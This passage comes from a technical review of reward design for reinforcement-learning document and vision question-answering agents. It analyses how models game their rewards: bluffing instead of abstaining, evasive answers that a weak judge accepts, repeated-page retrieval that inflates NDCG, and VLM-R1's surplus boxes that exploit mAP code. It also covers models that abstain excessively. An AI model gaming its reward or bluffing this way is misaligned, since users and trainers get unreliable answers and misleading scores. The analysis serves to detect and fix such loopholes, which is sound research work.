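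How high a share is too high depends on the policy as well as the judge. Let p be the chance that an honest attempt is right, t the chance that the judge accepts a right answer, and f the chance that it accepts some particular kind of evasive answer. If the judge nearly always rejects honest mistakes, evasion earns more on average when

f > p · t

With t = 0.95, a policy that gets 80% of questions right would gain by evading only if the judge accepted more than 76% of evasive answers. For a policy that gets 30% right, the threshold is about 29%. A weak judge therefore does the most damage on questions that the model often fails, and designers choose such questions for the reasons described in the previous section.

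A judge's overall error rate can hide a certain form of wrong answer that it tends to accept. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, summarise a result by Rad and colleagues (2026) that a noisy verifier reverses learning only if it accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. Few judges are that bad on average. But once a policy has found a form that the judge tends to accept, its wrong answers are no longer typical, so the judge's acceptance rate for that form matters more than its average.

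One response is to use a larger judge that also checks the reasoning. StepFun's *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a 10-billion-parameter vision-language model trained on a wide range of visual tasks, including charts. The verifier is GPT-OSS-120B, a language model about twelve times the size of the policy. It accepts equivalent expressions and different formatting, and penalises correct answers that rest on flawed or unsupported reasoning. This penalty addresses lucky guesses, which none of the text comparisons can detect. But GPT-OSS-120B has no image input, so it can check whether the reasoning supports the answer but not whether it describes the picture correctly. A chain that misreports a chart and then argues consistently from the error would look sound.

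StepFun also screened its training questions for how easily the verifier could check them. GPT-OSS-120B made four independent passes over each question, and StepFun kept only those on which all four agreed. This removes questions whose gold answers are too loose to grade consistently, but it doesn't catch errors that the judge makes every time, because all four passes will agree.

### Penalties for invented references and unjustified certainty

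For open-ended requests, which have no gold answer, StepFun has a reward model compare each response with one from a stronger model. The team adds several penalties to limit reward hacking. If a check finds a fabricated reference or link, the reward drops to zero. Another penalty targets overconfident claims, to encourage the model to express uncertainty when a request is ambiguous or incomplete. The technical report gives no formulas for these penalties. They aren't used in the earlier training stage with checkable answers, which is closer to document questions.

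The reference check would be easier for document search than for open-ended conversation. The search software has a record of which pages it returned, so it can detect, without a judge, when the model cites a page it never opened. Checking whether an opened page supports the claim still requires reading the page.

Setting the reward to zero for an invented reference does little to deter invention when the answer is likely to be wrong, because most of the rewards described above already give a wrong answer zero. Inventing a reference then loses no reward, and might gain some if the check sometimes misses it. To discourage invention in these cases, the penalty has to bring the reward below that of a wrong answer with no invented reference. The same reasoning applies to abstention.

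### When abstaining pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c. If the model's best answer is right with probability p, answering earns p − (1 − p)c on average. This is more than abstaining earns when

p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 1, the model should answer if it is more likely right than wrong, and with c = 3, it should answer only if it is at least 75% sure. With c = 0, guessing always raises the expected reward, however small the chance of being right. Bottman and Oblomkov trace the rule to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to answer, and note that Kalai and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models.

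Most of the answer rewards in this section set c to 0. On an answerable question, Doc-V*'s reward gives 0 for both an unrelated wrong answer and an abstention. A near miss can score 0.75 under ANLS, so a wrong guess at a textual answer is sometimes rewarded.

Training questions that annotators have marked as unanswerable change the calculation, because there abstaining is the gold answer and earns 1. If u is the probability that the documents don't contain the answer, abstaining earns u on average, and answering pays when

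p > (u + c) / (1 + c)

Suppose the model has a 30% chance that its best guess is right and a 20% chance that the question is unanswerable. With no penalty for wrong answers (c = 0), it should guess, even though it will be wrong 70% of the time. With c = 1, the confidence it needs to guess rises to 60%, so it should abstain. Including unanswerable questions in the training set helps, but without a penalty for wrong answers, the model still guesses in many cases where a user would want to be told that the evidence is missing.

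All this assumes the verifier recognises an abstention. If the gold answer is "not answerable" and the model writes "the document does not say", both exact match and ANLS with a threshold of 0.5 give 0. The simplest remedy is to have the model abstain with a fixed phrase, or a separate action, which software can detect without comparing text.

### A trained agent that abstains less

Zheng and colleagues report how Doc-V* handles unanswerable questions in MMLongBench-Doc. They compare the finished agent with Qwen2.5-VL, the model it started from, which received pages from a single round of retrieval. They repeat the comparison using ColQwen, which searches page images, and using BM25 and BGE-Large, which search text. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly, with abstaining counted as correct when a question is unanswerable.

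| Search engine | Model | Evidence on one page | Evidence on several pages | Unanswerable | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColQwen | untrained | 37.0 | 13.4 | 70.4 | 35.5 |
| ColQwen | Doc-V* | 54.6 | 23.5 | 45.7 | 42.1 |
| BGE-Large | untrained | 31.2 | 9.8 | 77.1 | 33.0 |
| BGE-Large | Doc-V* | 45.7 | 18.5 | 45.7 | 36.3 |
| BM25 | untrained | 32.7 | 11.3 | 71.3 | 32.9 |
| BM25 | Doc-V* | 48.4 | 20.4 | 43.0 | 37.5 |

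With each search engine, the trained agent does much better on questions the document answers but much worse on questions it doesn't. The agent gives an answer to more than half of these unanswerable questions.

The loss is hard to see in the overall score because most questions are answerable. The category scores imply that about a fifth are unanswerable. With ColQwen, the improvement on answerable questions adds about 11.5 points to the overall score and the decline on unanswerable ones subtracts about 4.9, which gives the reported gain of 6.6. If a little over a third of the questions were unanswerable, the two models would tie. A system could easily face that mix when people use it on documents that may not be relevant.

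The untrained model's 70.4% somewhat overstates its ability to recognize unanswerable questions. A model that always abstained would score 100% on those questions and 0% on the rest, and this one may abstain on many questions that it could have answered. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often either model abstains when an answer exists. Some of the decline may have come from training the model to be less overcautious, but the agent would still be poor at telling the two kinds of question apart.

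We can't tell which stage of training caused the decline, because the two models differ in the search loop, the supervised training and the reinforcement learning, and the paper gives no score on unanswerable questions for the supervised model alone. The supervised examples included unanswerable questions, but Zheng and colleagues don't say whether the reinforcement learning questions did. Supervised training alone can lower abstention, as the 4.4-point drop in DocPilot showed. Bottman and Oblomkov cite Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), who found that reinforcement learning also made models less likely to refuse unanswerable mathematics problems. Adding such problems to the training set, with a reward for refusing only those, restored the refusals.

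The abstention score also depends on how the trained agent searches. When Zheng and colleagues limited each query to one page, Doc-V* abstained correctly on 56.1% of unanswerable questions, compared with 39.9% at two pages per query and 48.4% at five. Overall accuracy was only 1.6 points lower with one page than with the default setting, but accuracy on questions that need several pages fell from 23.5% to 17.0%. Varying the maximum number of steps between three and ten changed the abstention score by only about two points. Comparisons of abstention between systems should therefore hold search settings fixed.

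### How a reward teaches bluffing

Bottman and Oblomkov study the general problem of rewarding claims that nobody checks. Their main practical example is a model that must judge whether a program is correct. If it reports a bug, it must supply an input on which the program fails, and software can test that input. If it answers "correct", no test can confirm the answer, so the model always gets the reward, even when it is bluffing about a buggy program.

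Let the unchecked claim pay b, let a checked claim pay r if the check succeeds, and let p be the rate at which the model's checked claims succeed before training. The basic prediction is that honest behaviour survives when

p · r / b > 1

The researchers tested this in seven conditions, and no run above the threshold ended in collapse. Most runs well below it collapsed, leaving almost no honest verdicts. Some runs just below it recovered, because the check rewarded only successful attempts and p rose during training. When they replaced the check with a lottery that gave the same average reward at the start, every run below the threshold collapsed, because the lottery did not reward improvement.

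The models were small (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters), worked only with text and did not search. The tasks were synthetic logic puzzles, short Python functions and grade-school mathematics. Many of the results near the thresholds come from one or two runs.

It is hard to check a claim that the documents do not say something, because no single page proves that it is absent. If the reward for abstaining is a fixed amount b on every question, a policy whose answers are right less often than b will get more reward by abstaining on everything. The model then claims ignorance on questions it could have answered, which is the reverse of the failure seen in Doc-V*.

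The mathematics experiment tested a reward of the form described earlier, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of c for a wrong answer. The starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. The predicted turning point is c = 2.34, where c/(1 + c) equals this accuracy. Bottman and Oblomkov trained the model for 100 steps at each of four values of c and measured abstention on 500 new problems. Before training, the model abstained on 2% of them.

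| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Chance of being right at which answering pays | Problems left unanswered after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

At c = 2.9, the starting model was not accurate enough to earn more reward by answering than by declining. It kept answering because its accuracy on the training problems passed 75% within 40 steps. At c = 9.4, accuracy reached 80% in one run and 77% in the other, short of the required 90%, and the models almost entirely stopped answering.

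Under the formula, the model should answer a question only when its chance of being right is above the threshold, but training didn't produce this behavior. At the lower values of c, the model still answered most problems where its chance was below the threshold. At the highest value, it abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. It was somewhat selective at c = 2.9, abstaining on 11% of the problems it had often failed and 1% of the others. But changing c mostly moved the model between answering nearly everything and answering nearly nothing.

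### How answerable questions affect unanswerable ones

An explanation for this lack of selectivity is that questions share the model's parameters, so an update that makes it more willing to answer one question makes it more willing to answer others. Bottman and Oblomkov derive the size of the effect for a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Adapted to abstention, the expected push from a group of G attempts at one question is

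(G − 1) · h(1 − h) · (average reward for abstaining − average reward for answering)

where h is the model's current probability of abstaining on that question. A positive value pushes towards abstaining. The factor h(1 − h) is largest when the model abstains half the time and zero when it always makes the same choice. How much of the push carries over to other questions is a matter of measurement. In one of their models, updates from one class of logic puzzle reached the other class at practically full strength.

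Suppose a training set has four answerable questions for every unanswerable one, roughly the proportion in MMLongBench-Doc. Suppose also that h is the same for all of them, that the model's answers to answerable questions are right half the time, and that each question's push carries over fully to the others. With c = 0, the unanswerable question pushes towards abstaining with strength 1, and the four answerable ones push towards answering with a combined strength of 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the model becomes more willing to answer every question, including the unanswerable one. With c = 0.5, the unanswerable question pushes with strength 1.5 and the answerable ones with a combined strength of 4 × 0.25 = 1, so the model becomes more willing to abstain.

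This calculation could explain part of Doc-V*'s decline, but nobody has tested it on a document model. The puzzle and code models give their verdict at the start of the answer, while a search agent decides after reading several pages. By then, its input may differ enough between answerable and unanswerable questions to weaken the carry-over.

If the training set contains no unanswerable questions, nothing in training discourages the model from always answering. In one run, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a code model only on Python functions with bugs. Before training, the model recognised 80% of correct functions as correct, and after 30 steps it recognised none. Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily had a similar but weaker effect, even when training included both correct and buggy functions. With the reward at three times the basic threshold, two code models recognised only 45% and 52%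 of correct functions after 100 steps, compared with 80% and 74% before. A generous bonus for abstaining could similarly make a document model abstain on questions it can answer.

A model that has stopped abstaining may still distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions internally. The researchers fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on a logic-puzzle model before reinforcement learning. They then applied it unchanged to ten models that had stopped abstaining and bluffed instead. Given one random answerable puzzle and one random unanswerable puzzle, the probe still ranked the two correctly 92% to 99% of the time. Training had changed these models' answers more than their internal representations. If document models behave the same way, correcting the reward might restore abstention without teaching the model to recognise missing evidence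 from scratch.

### Setting the cost of a wrong answer

In practice, a penalty large enough to discourage guessing can make an inaccurate model stop attempting answers before it improves. Bottman and Oblomkov propose starting with a large reward for checked attempts and reducing it once the model's measured success rate reaches the threshold. On the harder of their two logic tasks, models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest in three runs. Models trained with the smaller reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15%, and recovered to at most 47%.

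For abstention, the equivalent is to start with a small c and raise it as accuracy improves, keeping c/(1 + c) below the model's current accuracy on the questions it answers. They didn't try this schedule on their abstention task, but they cite KARL (Gao and colleagues, 2026), which explores first and calibrates abstention in a later stage, because a fixed three-part reward had locked in excessive abstention early on.

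The threshold also depends on the training algorithm. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes how much a rare success counts relative to a guaranteed reward. For one of their logic models, Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that this division would let honest attempts survive whenever a success earns a higher reward than the bluff, even though about a quarter of the attempts fail. With standard GRPO, a designer should therefore treat c/(1 + c) as a starting value and adjust it based on the model's behavior.

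Setting c, the penalty for a wrong answer, requires measuring two rates on held-out questions during training: how often the model abstains when the documents contain the answer, and how often it answers when they don't. If only the first rises, the penalty is too high for the model's current accuracy. If only the second rises, the reward is training the model to guess. If both rise, the model is getting worse at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions, and changing c alone is unlikely to fix that.

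## Rewarding the search: finding the right pages with few queries

An answer reward affects the search only indirectly. If five attempts at a question all end in a wrong answer, they all score 0, although one may have opened the right page immediately and another may have spent every turn in the wrong document. If annotators have marked the gold pages, a verifier can score the search separately. VRAG-RL, UniDoc-RL, Doc-V* and MM-Doc-R1 each use a different formula to score it, and each formula fails to penalize some wasteful search or even rewards it.

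### Gold pages early in the list

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) is a standard measure of how well a search engine ranks its results. In VRAG-RL, Wang and colleagues apply it to the list of all pages that a trajectory retrieved, in the order in which they arrived. A gold page in place i earns 1/log₂(i + 1), and any other page earns nothing. The reward divides the total by what the gold pages would have earned had they all come first:

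r = Σ (over places i that hold a gold page) 1/log₂(i + 1) ÷ Σ (i from 1 to g) 1/log₂(i + 1)

g is the number of gold pages. With two gold pages, the best possible total is 1 + 0.631 = 1.631. If the trajectory retrieves a gold page, then an irrelevant one, then the other gold page, its total is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and the reward is 1.5/1.631 = 0.92. If it retrieves the gold pages fourth and fifth, the total is 0.431 + 0.387 = 0.818 and the reward is 0.50.

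In the paper's two example trajectories, each search returns one page, so a page's position in the list is the number of the search that found it. For the irrigation question, the second search found the table. If the page with that table was the only gold page, the trajectory's score was 0.63.

The discount is steep at first and then flattens. A single gold page earns 1 if found on the first search, 0.63 on the second, 0.50 on the third, 0.43 on the fourth and 0.39 on the fifth. The first wasted search therefore lowers the reward by 0.37, while the fourth lowers it by only 0.04. Giving up earns 0, so under this reward alone, a model that has failed several times should always search again.

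### Late pages and repeated pages

The table shows two further consequences of the formula for gold pages A and B. The last two columns differ in whether a second copy of a page counts as another gold page.

| Pages retrieved, in order | Reward if repeats count | Reward if each page counts once |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A, other, B | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| three others, A, B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
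| A, B, ten others | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| A, A | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| A, A, A | 1.31 | 0.61 |

The retrieval reward does not penalize irrelevant pages retrieved after all the gold pages. This seems inconsistent with Wang and colleagues' reason for the reward, which is that a long input interferes with the model's reading even when it contains the answer. For a question with two gold pages, a trajectory that finds both and then retrieves ten irrelevant pages still gets the full retrieval reward, despite its long input. Only the answer reward can discourage the extra searches, and only if they lead to wrong answers.

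Repeated pages may be a worse problem. As printed, the formula sums over the "stacked" retrieved images, and the paper doesn't mention removing duplicates. If repeats count, a model can earn the full reward by retrieving page A twice, without ever finding page B. Retrieving page A three times earns 1.31, which is above the intended maximum, and the total has no upper limit because each further copy adds to it. The model can benefit without knowing which pages are gold, by repeating a query that returned a useful page.

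GRPO would quickly reinforce this. Suppose all five attempts in a group answer correctly, but four retrieve A and B once each and the fifth retrieves A three times. The fifth attempt has an advantage of +2 and the others have −0.5, so training favours repeated retrieval.

No source reports that VRAG-RL's model does this. The trained model finished nearly all its trajectories, which suggests that it didn't repeat itself endlessly, but a model could retrieve the same page three times and still finish. Anyone who reuses the reward should check how the code builds the list before training.

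The fix is to count each page only the first time it appears. It's better to leave the second copy in the list as an irrelevant page than to delete it, because the wasted search then lowers the reward for A, A, B to 0.92. Doc-V* instead avoids the problem with a search tool that ranks only pages the agent hasn't opened yet, so a repeated query returns something new.

### Several results per search

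When each search returns several pages, we need a rule for ordering the combined list. Suppose a question has two gold pages, each search returns three results, and two well-chosen queries each put a gold page on top. If the list places the second search's results after the first's, the gold pages rank 1st and 4th and the reward is 0.88. The model loses reward for irrelevant results it could not have avoided.

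In UniDoc-RL, Wang and colleagues interleave the search results by rank, listing the top result of each search first, then the second result of each, and so on. In the example, this moves the gold pages to positions 1 and 2, and the reward is 1. This suits questions that need several searches, because pages found by a good second query no longer come after all of the first query's results.

Interleaving also penalizes some later searches. If the only gold page came second in the first search and the model stops there, the page is in place 2 and the reward is 0.63. After two more searches that find nothing relevant, the page is in place 4 and the reward is 0.43. But if the gold page came first in the first search, it stays in place 1 however many searches follow.

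Repeats are still a problem because two rewordings of one query can both rank the same gold page first. The UniDoc-RL paper names NDCG but does not specify how it handles repeats. Some implementations compute the ideal total by sorting the retrieved list itself, which keeps the reward at or below 1. But a trajectory that finds only one of two gold pages and ranks it first would then earn the maximum reward, because the missing page is not in the list being sorted.

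### Choosing among the results

After each search, the UniDoc-RL model picks a page to keep. The selection reward is 1 if that page is gold and 0 if not, averaged over all searches in the trajectory. When a search returns no gold page, every choice would score 0, and Wang and colleagues argue that the model would then learn nothing about which candidates are more relevant. They therefore treat the search engine's top result as correct in those cases.

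Using the top result as a substitute label rewards the model for agreeing with the search engine's ranking, which the selection step is meant to correct. Still, the top result is the search engine's best guess, and because gold labels are often incomplete, it may well be a useful page that annotators missed.

Suppose four of ten searches return no gold page, and the gold page is the top result in three of the other six. A model that always picks the top result earns 7 out of 10. A model that picks the gold page whenever it is returned, and otherwise picks at random among three candidates, earns 6 + 4/3, or about 7.3. Always picking the top result therefore earns nearly as much reward as judging the pages well. Without the substitute label, the two models would earn 3 and 6.

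After a failed search, the model should recognise that none of the pages are suitable and search again, but the selection reward gives full marks for selecting the top result even if it is irrelevant. Because of the averaging, a useless search can even offset an earlier mistake. For example, a model whose first search returns the only gold page in second place, and which selects the wrong result, gets a search reward of 0.63 and a selection reward of 0. If it then runs a useless second search and selects the top result, the search reward falls to 0.50 but the selection reward rises to 0.50. UniDoc-RL gives each of these rewards a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.6 for the answer, so their combined contribution rises from 0.063 to 0.100.

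These are again consequences of the formula, but in practice the substitute label probably applied to a minority of searches, because Wang and colleagues chose training questions for which the model already retrieved relevant pages. The selection step also raised recall on all three benchmarks, so the model evidently learned to do more than take the top result. The paper's ablation adds the whole selection reward at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the substitute label.

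Two simpler designs would avoid the conflict. One leaves searches without a gold page out of the average, so the selection reward covers only choices that can be checked against the labels. The other gives the model a "none of these" option and rewards choosing it when no gold page is present. The second teaches the more useful skill but depends more on the labels, since it would penalize the model for keeping a good page that annotators overlooked.

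### Declaring which pages matter

Doc-V* scores the list of pages that the agent has named as relevant, whatever else it opened. Zheng and colleagues compare this list with the gold pages using an F-score that gives recall more weight than precision:

F = (1 + β²) · precision · recall / (β² · precision + recall), with β² = 2

If the agent lists n pages, h of them gold, and there are g gold pages in all, this simplifies to

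F = 3h / (2g + n)

When there is one gold page, listing it alone scores 1. Adding one wrong page lowers the score to 0.75, two to 0.60, and seven to 0.30. When there are two gold pages, listing only one of them scores 0.60, the same as listing both along with four wrong pages. The weighting therefore penalizes missing a gold page much more than listing a wrong one.

How much it tolerates follows from the simplified formula. Adding a page that has a chance q of being gold raises the expected score when

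q > F / 3

where F is the score of the list so far. Since F can't exceed 1, it always pays to list a page that is more than one-third likely to be gold. For the ordinary F1 score, the corresponding threshold is F/2.

An agent that can't tell the pages apart should therefore list them all. If a search returns four pages, including the only gold page, listing one at random earns 0.25 on average, and listing all four earns 0.50.

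Zheng and colleagues compared the pages that Doc-V* opened by searching with the gold pages. Precision was 39.0% on SlideVQA and 33.1% on MMLongBench-Doc, and recall was 95.7% and 75.4%. Putting these averages into the F-score gives roughly 0.64 and 0.53 for an agent that lists every page it retrieves without reading any. Those scores are fairly generous for an agent that reads nothing, although careful reading can still score much higher. The trained agent does seem to select among the pages it retrieves. On MMLongBench-Doc, the ordinary F1 score was 42.1 for the pages that searches returned and 49.7 for the pages the agent declared. Training rewards something close to this declared-page score, so the score is better evidence of how well the agent learned the reward than of whether it used the pages in its answer.

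The reward doesn't depend on how many pages the agent opened or in what order, so an agent can open twenty pages, list the right one and get the full reward. The published formula also doesn't require the agent to have opened the pages it lists. Since the agent begins with numbered thumbnails of the whole document, it could list a promising page without reading it. Software can prevent this by dropping unopened pages from the list before computing the score.

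### Too much searching and too little

Giving a model extra pages can make its answers less accurate. When Zheng and colleagues gave the untrained Qwen2.5-VL model every page of each document in MMLongBench-Doc, it answered 28.0% of questions correctly, compared with 36.1% when it received only the five top-ranked pages from a search. For documents longer than 80 pages, it scored 21.9% with all pages and 30.9% with five, while Doc-V* scored 40.7%.

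MM-Doc-R1 has the most permissive search reward of the four systems. Lin and colleagues add the recall of the pages the agent read to an answer score. The reward has no penalty for reading irrelevant pages, so an agent with enough turns could get the full recall reward by reading the whole document.

Lin and colleagues' trained agent read 3.35 pages per question on average and reached 66.3% recall, slightly more than ColQwen reached with five pages (65.4%). But training raised the average time per question from 109 to 154 seconds, which they attribute to more exploration. The shortest time rose from 11 to 23 seconds, while the longest fell from 397 to 316. The easiest questions seem to take longer after training, as one would expect from a reward that doesn't penalize effort, though they don't test that explanation.

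In Doc-V*, by contrast, reinforcement learning lowered the average number of pages per question on MMLongBench-Doc from 6.4 to 5.6, while accuracy rose slightly. The Doc-V* reward doesn't penalise opening pages either, although it penalises a trajectory that exceeds eight steps. So training with a search reward doesn't always increase searching, even when opening pages carries no penalty. The F-score penalises wrong pages on the list, which may have made the agent more selective about what it opened, but the step limit or the answer reward could also explain the drop.

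Searching too little is also still a problem. MM-Doc-R1 had 66.3% recall, so about a third of the evidence pages went unread. An agent that has missed one of two necessary pages can only guess or abstain on an answerable question.

Unanswerable questions have no gold pages, so all these formulas divide by zero and the designer has to set the search reward to a constant. Any constant works, because GRPO ignores a value that all attempts share. But the search reward then can't encourage careful searching on these questions, while on answerable ones it always favours finding another gold page over stopping. Lin and colleagues report that standard GRPO lowered their 8-billion-parameter system's accuracy on unanswerable questions from 73.9% to 60.5%, and that their own variant of GRPO lowered it to 68.2%. The answer reward may be responsible for much of this drop, and the experiment doesn't separate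 its effect from that of the search reward.

### Charging for each action

Subtracting a fixed amount δ from the reward for every search would limit searching more directly. None of the four systems does this, so the numbers here are illustrative. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, one more search is worthwhile when it raises the chance of a right answer by more than δ. With δ = 0.05, a search that raises the chance from 30% to 50% is worthwhile, but one that raises it from 90% to 93% is not.

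Under GRPO, only relative differences in reward within a group matter, but that calculation treats rewards as absolute amounts. Suppose all five attempts at a hard question fail, after one, two, three, four and five searches. Their rewards then differ only by the search penalty, and their advantages are +1.41, +0.71, 0, −0.71 and −1.41, whether δ is 0.05 or 0.0001. Training therefore reinforces the attempt that gave up first, on the kind of question where the model needs to search more, and making the penalty smaller does not prevent this.

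Applying the search penalty only to right answers keeps training from favouring wrong answers that used fewer searches. All wrong answers then earn 0, so a group containing only wrong answers has no effect. In a group where every answer is right, training favours the attempt with the fewest searches, as intended. But that attempt may have answered from general knowledge without searching at all. A designer who wants grounded answers can exempt the first search from the penalty and give no credit for answers produced without a search. Questions that need several pages should have more exempt searches.

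The opposite approach is to reward actions, which may appeal when the supervised model hardly uses some tool. If the bonus is for using the tool at least once, the model can earn it most easily with one perfunctory call, whatever the question requires. A bonus for every call is worse, because the model can collect it by filling the remaining turns with useless calls. VRAG-RL's formula would give this kind of bonus for every return to a gold page if it counted repeats. Setting a target number of calls for each question, perhaps taken from a teacher's trajectory, limits the padding, but the model can still meet the target with useless calls.

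These bonuses all depend on how many actions the model takes, not on what those actions return. A reward for finding gold pages is harder to earn with unproductive actions, as long as each page counts only once.

### Gold pages or the answer alone

The main reason to score pages is that it provides a training signal when the answer reward provides none. Suppose a model finds the gold page in 40% of its attempts but answers correctly in only 5%. With groups of five and a reward for the answer alone, 77% of groups provide no signal, as calculated in the first section. If the reward also depends on whether the attempt found the page, at most 9% of groups provide no signal. The page reward helps most early in training and on hard questions.

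A search reward helps less if the model can already find the pages. Retrieval mostly succeeded on UniDoc-RL's training questions, so the search rewards probably differed little within a group. This may partly explain why adding the search reward raised UniDoc-RL's accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 7.8 points for the retrieval-based reward in VRAG-RL's ablation.

Page rewards offer only limited protection against lucky guesses. In the first section's electricity example, Doc-V*'s weights would give 0.3 to each of the four attempts that find the chart but misread it, and 0.6 to the one that guesses the correct hour. The guesser then has an advantage of +2 and the others −0.5, the same as without the page reward. The four attempts would score higher than the guess only if finding the page earned more than answering correctly. The page reward does help in groups where another attempt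 finds the page and reads it correctly, since that attempt earns 0.9, more than the guess's 0.6.

Models also struggle to answer questions when they already have the right pages. Lin and colleagues gave two models the gold pages directly. On questions with evidence on several pages, Qwen3-8B answered 35.7% correctly and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 20.5%. Their trained agent, which had to search for the pages, reached 31.2%. The comparison isn't exact because the agent combines a language model with a separate reader, but it suggests that even with perfect search, models would answer most of these questions incorrectly.

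However, search rewards depend on labels, which can be incomplete. If annotators marked a table but not the summary that repeats its number, a model that finds the summary and answers correctly gets no search reward. If it goes on to search for the table, VRAG-RL's formula gives it 0.63, and Doc-V*'s gives it 0.75 for listing both pages, so the reward teaches the model to keep searching after it has the answer.

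Labels can also include more pages than a question needs. If annotators marked two pages when either would be enough, a model that stops after finding one gets a reward of 0.61 under VRAG-RL's formula and 0.60 under Doc-V*'s. Recall-based rewards treat every gold page as necessary, but many annotated datasets don't distinguish pages that a reader needs together from pages that repeat each other. When it is known which pages are interchangeable, the verifier can count them as one.

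An outcome-only reward, like that of Search-R1, needs no page labels, so a designer can train on far more questions. But it rewards any route to the right answer, including guessing. A compromise between this and a reward based on page labels would be to have a judge model decide whether the opened pages support the answer, as GPT-4o did in filtering Doc-V*'s supervised examples. Running such a judge on every trajectory in reinforcement learning takes more compute and gives the policy another scorer to exploit.

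The choice of reward depends largely on how complete the collection's labels are, which a designer can estimate before training. To do this, a person can read the pages the starting model opened in attempts where it answered correctly but scored 0 for the search. If most of these pages contain the answer, the labels omit valid evidence, and a page reward would penalize good searches. If most don't, the model was guessing, and an outcome-only reward would reinforce those guesses.

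## Rewarding the use of visual evidence and the reasoning chain

A model can open the right page and still answer from memory, from the wording of the question or by guessing, while its reasoning chain describes a bar or a table row that isn't on the page. If the answer is correct, a trajectory like this earns the maximum reward when only the answer and the search are scored.

An outcome reward does little to improve how well a model reads images. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, trained a vision-language model with GRPO and classified its errors on WeMath, a set of mathematics questions with diagrams. Training substantially reduced reasoning errors but hardly changed errors in reading the image. To reduce these reading errors, a designer can score where the model looks or how accurately it describes the image.

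### Scoring a crop by its overlap

The usual score for a crop is intersection over union (IoU). If P is the region that the model crops and G is the gold region, then

IoU = area(P ∩ G) / area(P ∪ G)

The numerator is the area that the two regions share, and the denominator is the area that they cover together. A simpler score, coverage, divides the shared area by the area of G alone. The difference matters when the crop is too large. Suppose the gold region takes up 5% of the page:

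| Crop | Coverage | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| exactly the gold region | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| the gold region plus a margin of 10% on each side | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| the gold region plus an equal area around it | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| half of the gold region | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| the whole page | 1.00 | 0.05 |

Under a coverage reward, a model can get the maximum score by always cropping the whole page, although such a crop adds no detail. Intersection over union (IoU) penalizes this, but it doesn't measure how useful a crop is for reading. A crop that contains the whole relevant region plus an equal area of surroundings scores 0.50, and so does a crop that contains only half the region and may omit the number the model needs.

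The score also depends on what the annotators outlined. If the gold region is one row of a 20-row table, a crop of the whole table scores 0.05, even though it includes the column headings needed to understand the row. UniDoc-RL has the opposite problem. Its gold regions are whole paragraphs, tables and charts, so a model that crops only the row it needs from the same table scores 0.05. A more lenient reward would give full marks to any crop that contains the whole gold region and is no more than, say, three times as large.

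UniDoc-RL (Wang and colleagues) compares each crop with the gold region that it matches best. The paper doesn't specify how the scores of several crops are combined, but if they are averaged, missing a region doesn't lower the reward. On a question that compares two charts, a model that crops one chart perfectly and ignores the other would score 1. If it also cropped the second chart, with an IoU of 0.6, its average would drop to 0.8, so the reward would discourage a crop that the question requires. Computing a single IoU between the combined area of the crops and the combined area of the gold regions avoids this. If the charts were the same size, the first crop alone would score 0.50, and adding the second would raise the score to 0.75, assuming it contains the whole chart and some surroundings.

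The formula also does not specify the reward for a trajectory without any crop, or how to score questions where the teacher model did not crop, so a designer has to decide both. If a missing crop scores 0 and a poor one scores slightly more, the model gets a higher reward for cropping even pages it can already read.

UniDoc-RL's model cropped more often and more tightly after reinforcement learning, but the evidence that the crop reward caused this is weak. The crop rates given earlier, 2.4% before and 13.3% after, come from different benchmarks, so they don't measure the size of the change. Wang and colleagues don't count the whole-page crops, and they give no crop rate for a model trained without the crop reward. Accuracy is slightly better evidence of the reward's effect. Adding the crop reward to the other rewards raised overall accuracy from 70.6% to 71.0%. Most of the gain came on MMLongBench-Doc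 (36.6% to 38.0%), while accuracy on ViDoSeek fell from 77.8% to 77.4%.

### How a model earned reward with surplus boxes

Rewards for lists of boxes have a known exploit. *VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to detect objects. The prompt named several kinds of object, some of them absent from the image, and the model had to output a labelled box for each object it found. The reward was mean average precision (mAP), a standard detection score that combines how many boxes are right with how many objects the model finds.

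The official code for computing mAP skips any category that has no ground-truth box in the image. Predicting boxes for absent categories therefore did not lower the model's score, and the model learned to output boxes for every category in the prompt, many of them duplicates. The outputs grew much longer during training, especially without the KL penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

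On a test that counted all categories, the untrained model scored 14.2 and the model trained on mAP scored 11.8. Shen and colleagues then multiplied the reward by

min(1, number of gold boxes / number of predicted boxes)

A model that outputs twelve boxes for three objects now keeps a quarter of its reward. With this factor, the trained model scored 21.1. It also began to identify the objects in its reasoning before drawing any boxes.

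The same factor would limit surplus crops on a document page. If the reward averages over best matches, ten copies of one good crop score as well as one copy, and the factor would reduce their reward to a tenth. It would not help with missed regions, because it only penalises too many boxes. It would also penalise a model for correcting itself, since a model that crops the wrong column and then the right one has made two crops where one was enough.

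Average precision normally penalises false boxes. The loophole came from how the software treated absent categories, and it would have been hard to spot in the formula. A designer can look for such loopholes before training by running the scoring code on deliberately bad trajectories, such as ones that crop the whole page, repeat a crop ten times or crop a page with no evidence.

### Penalising statements that misdescribe the image

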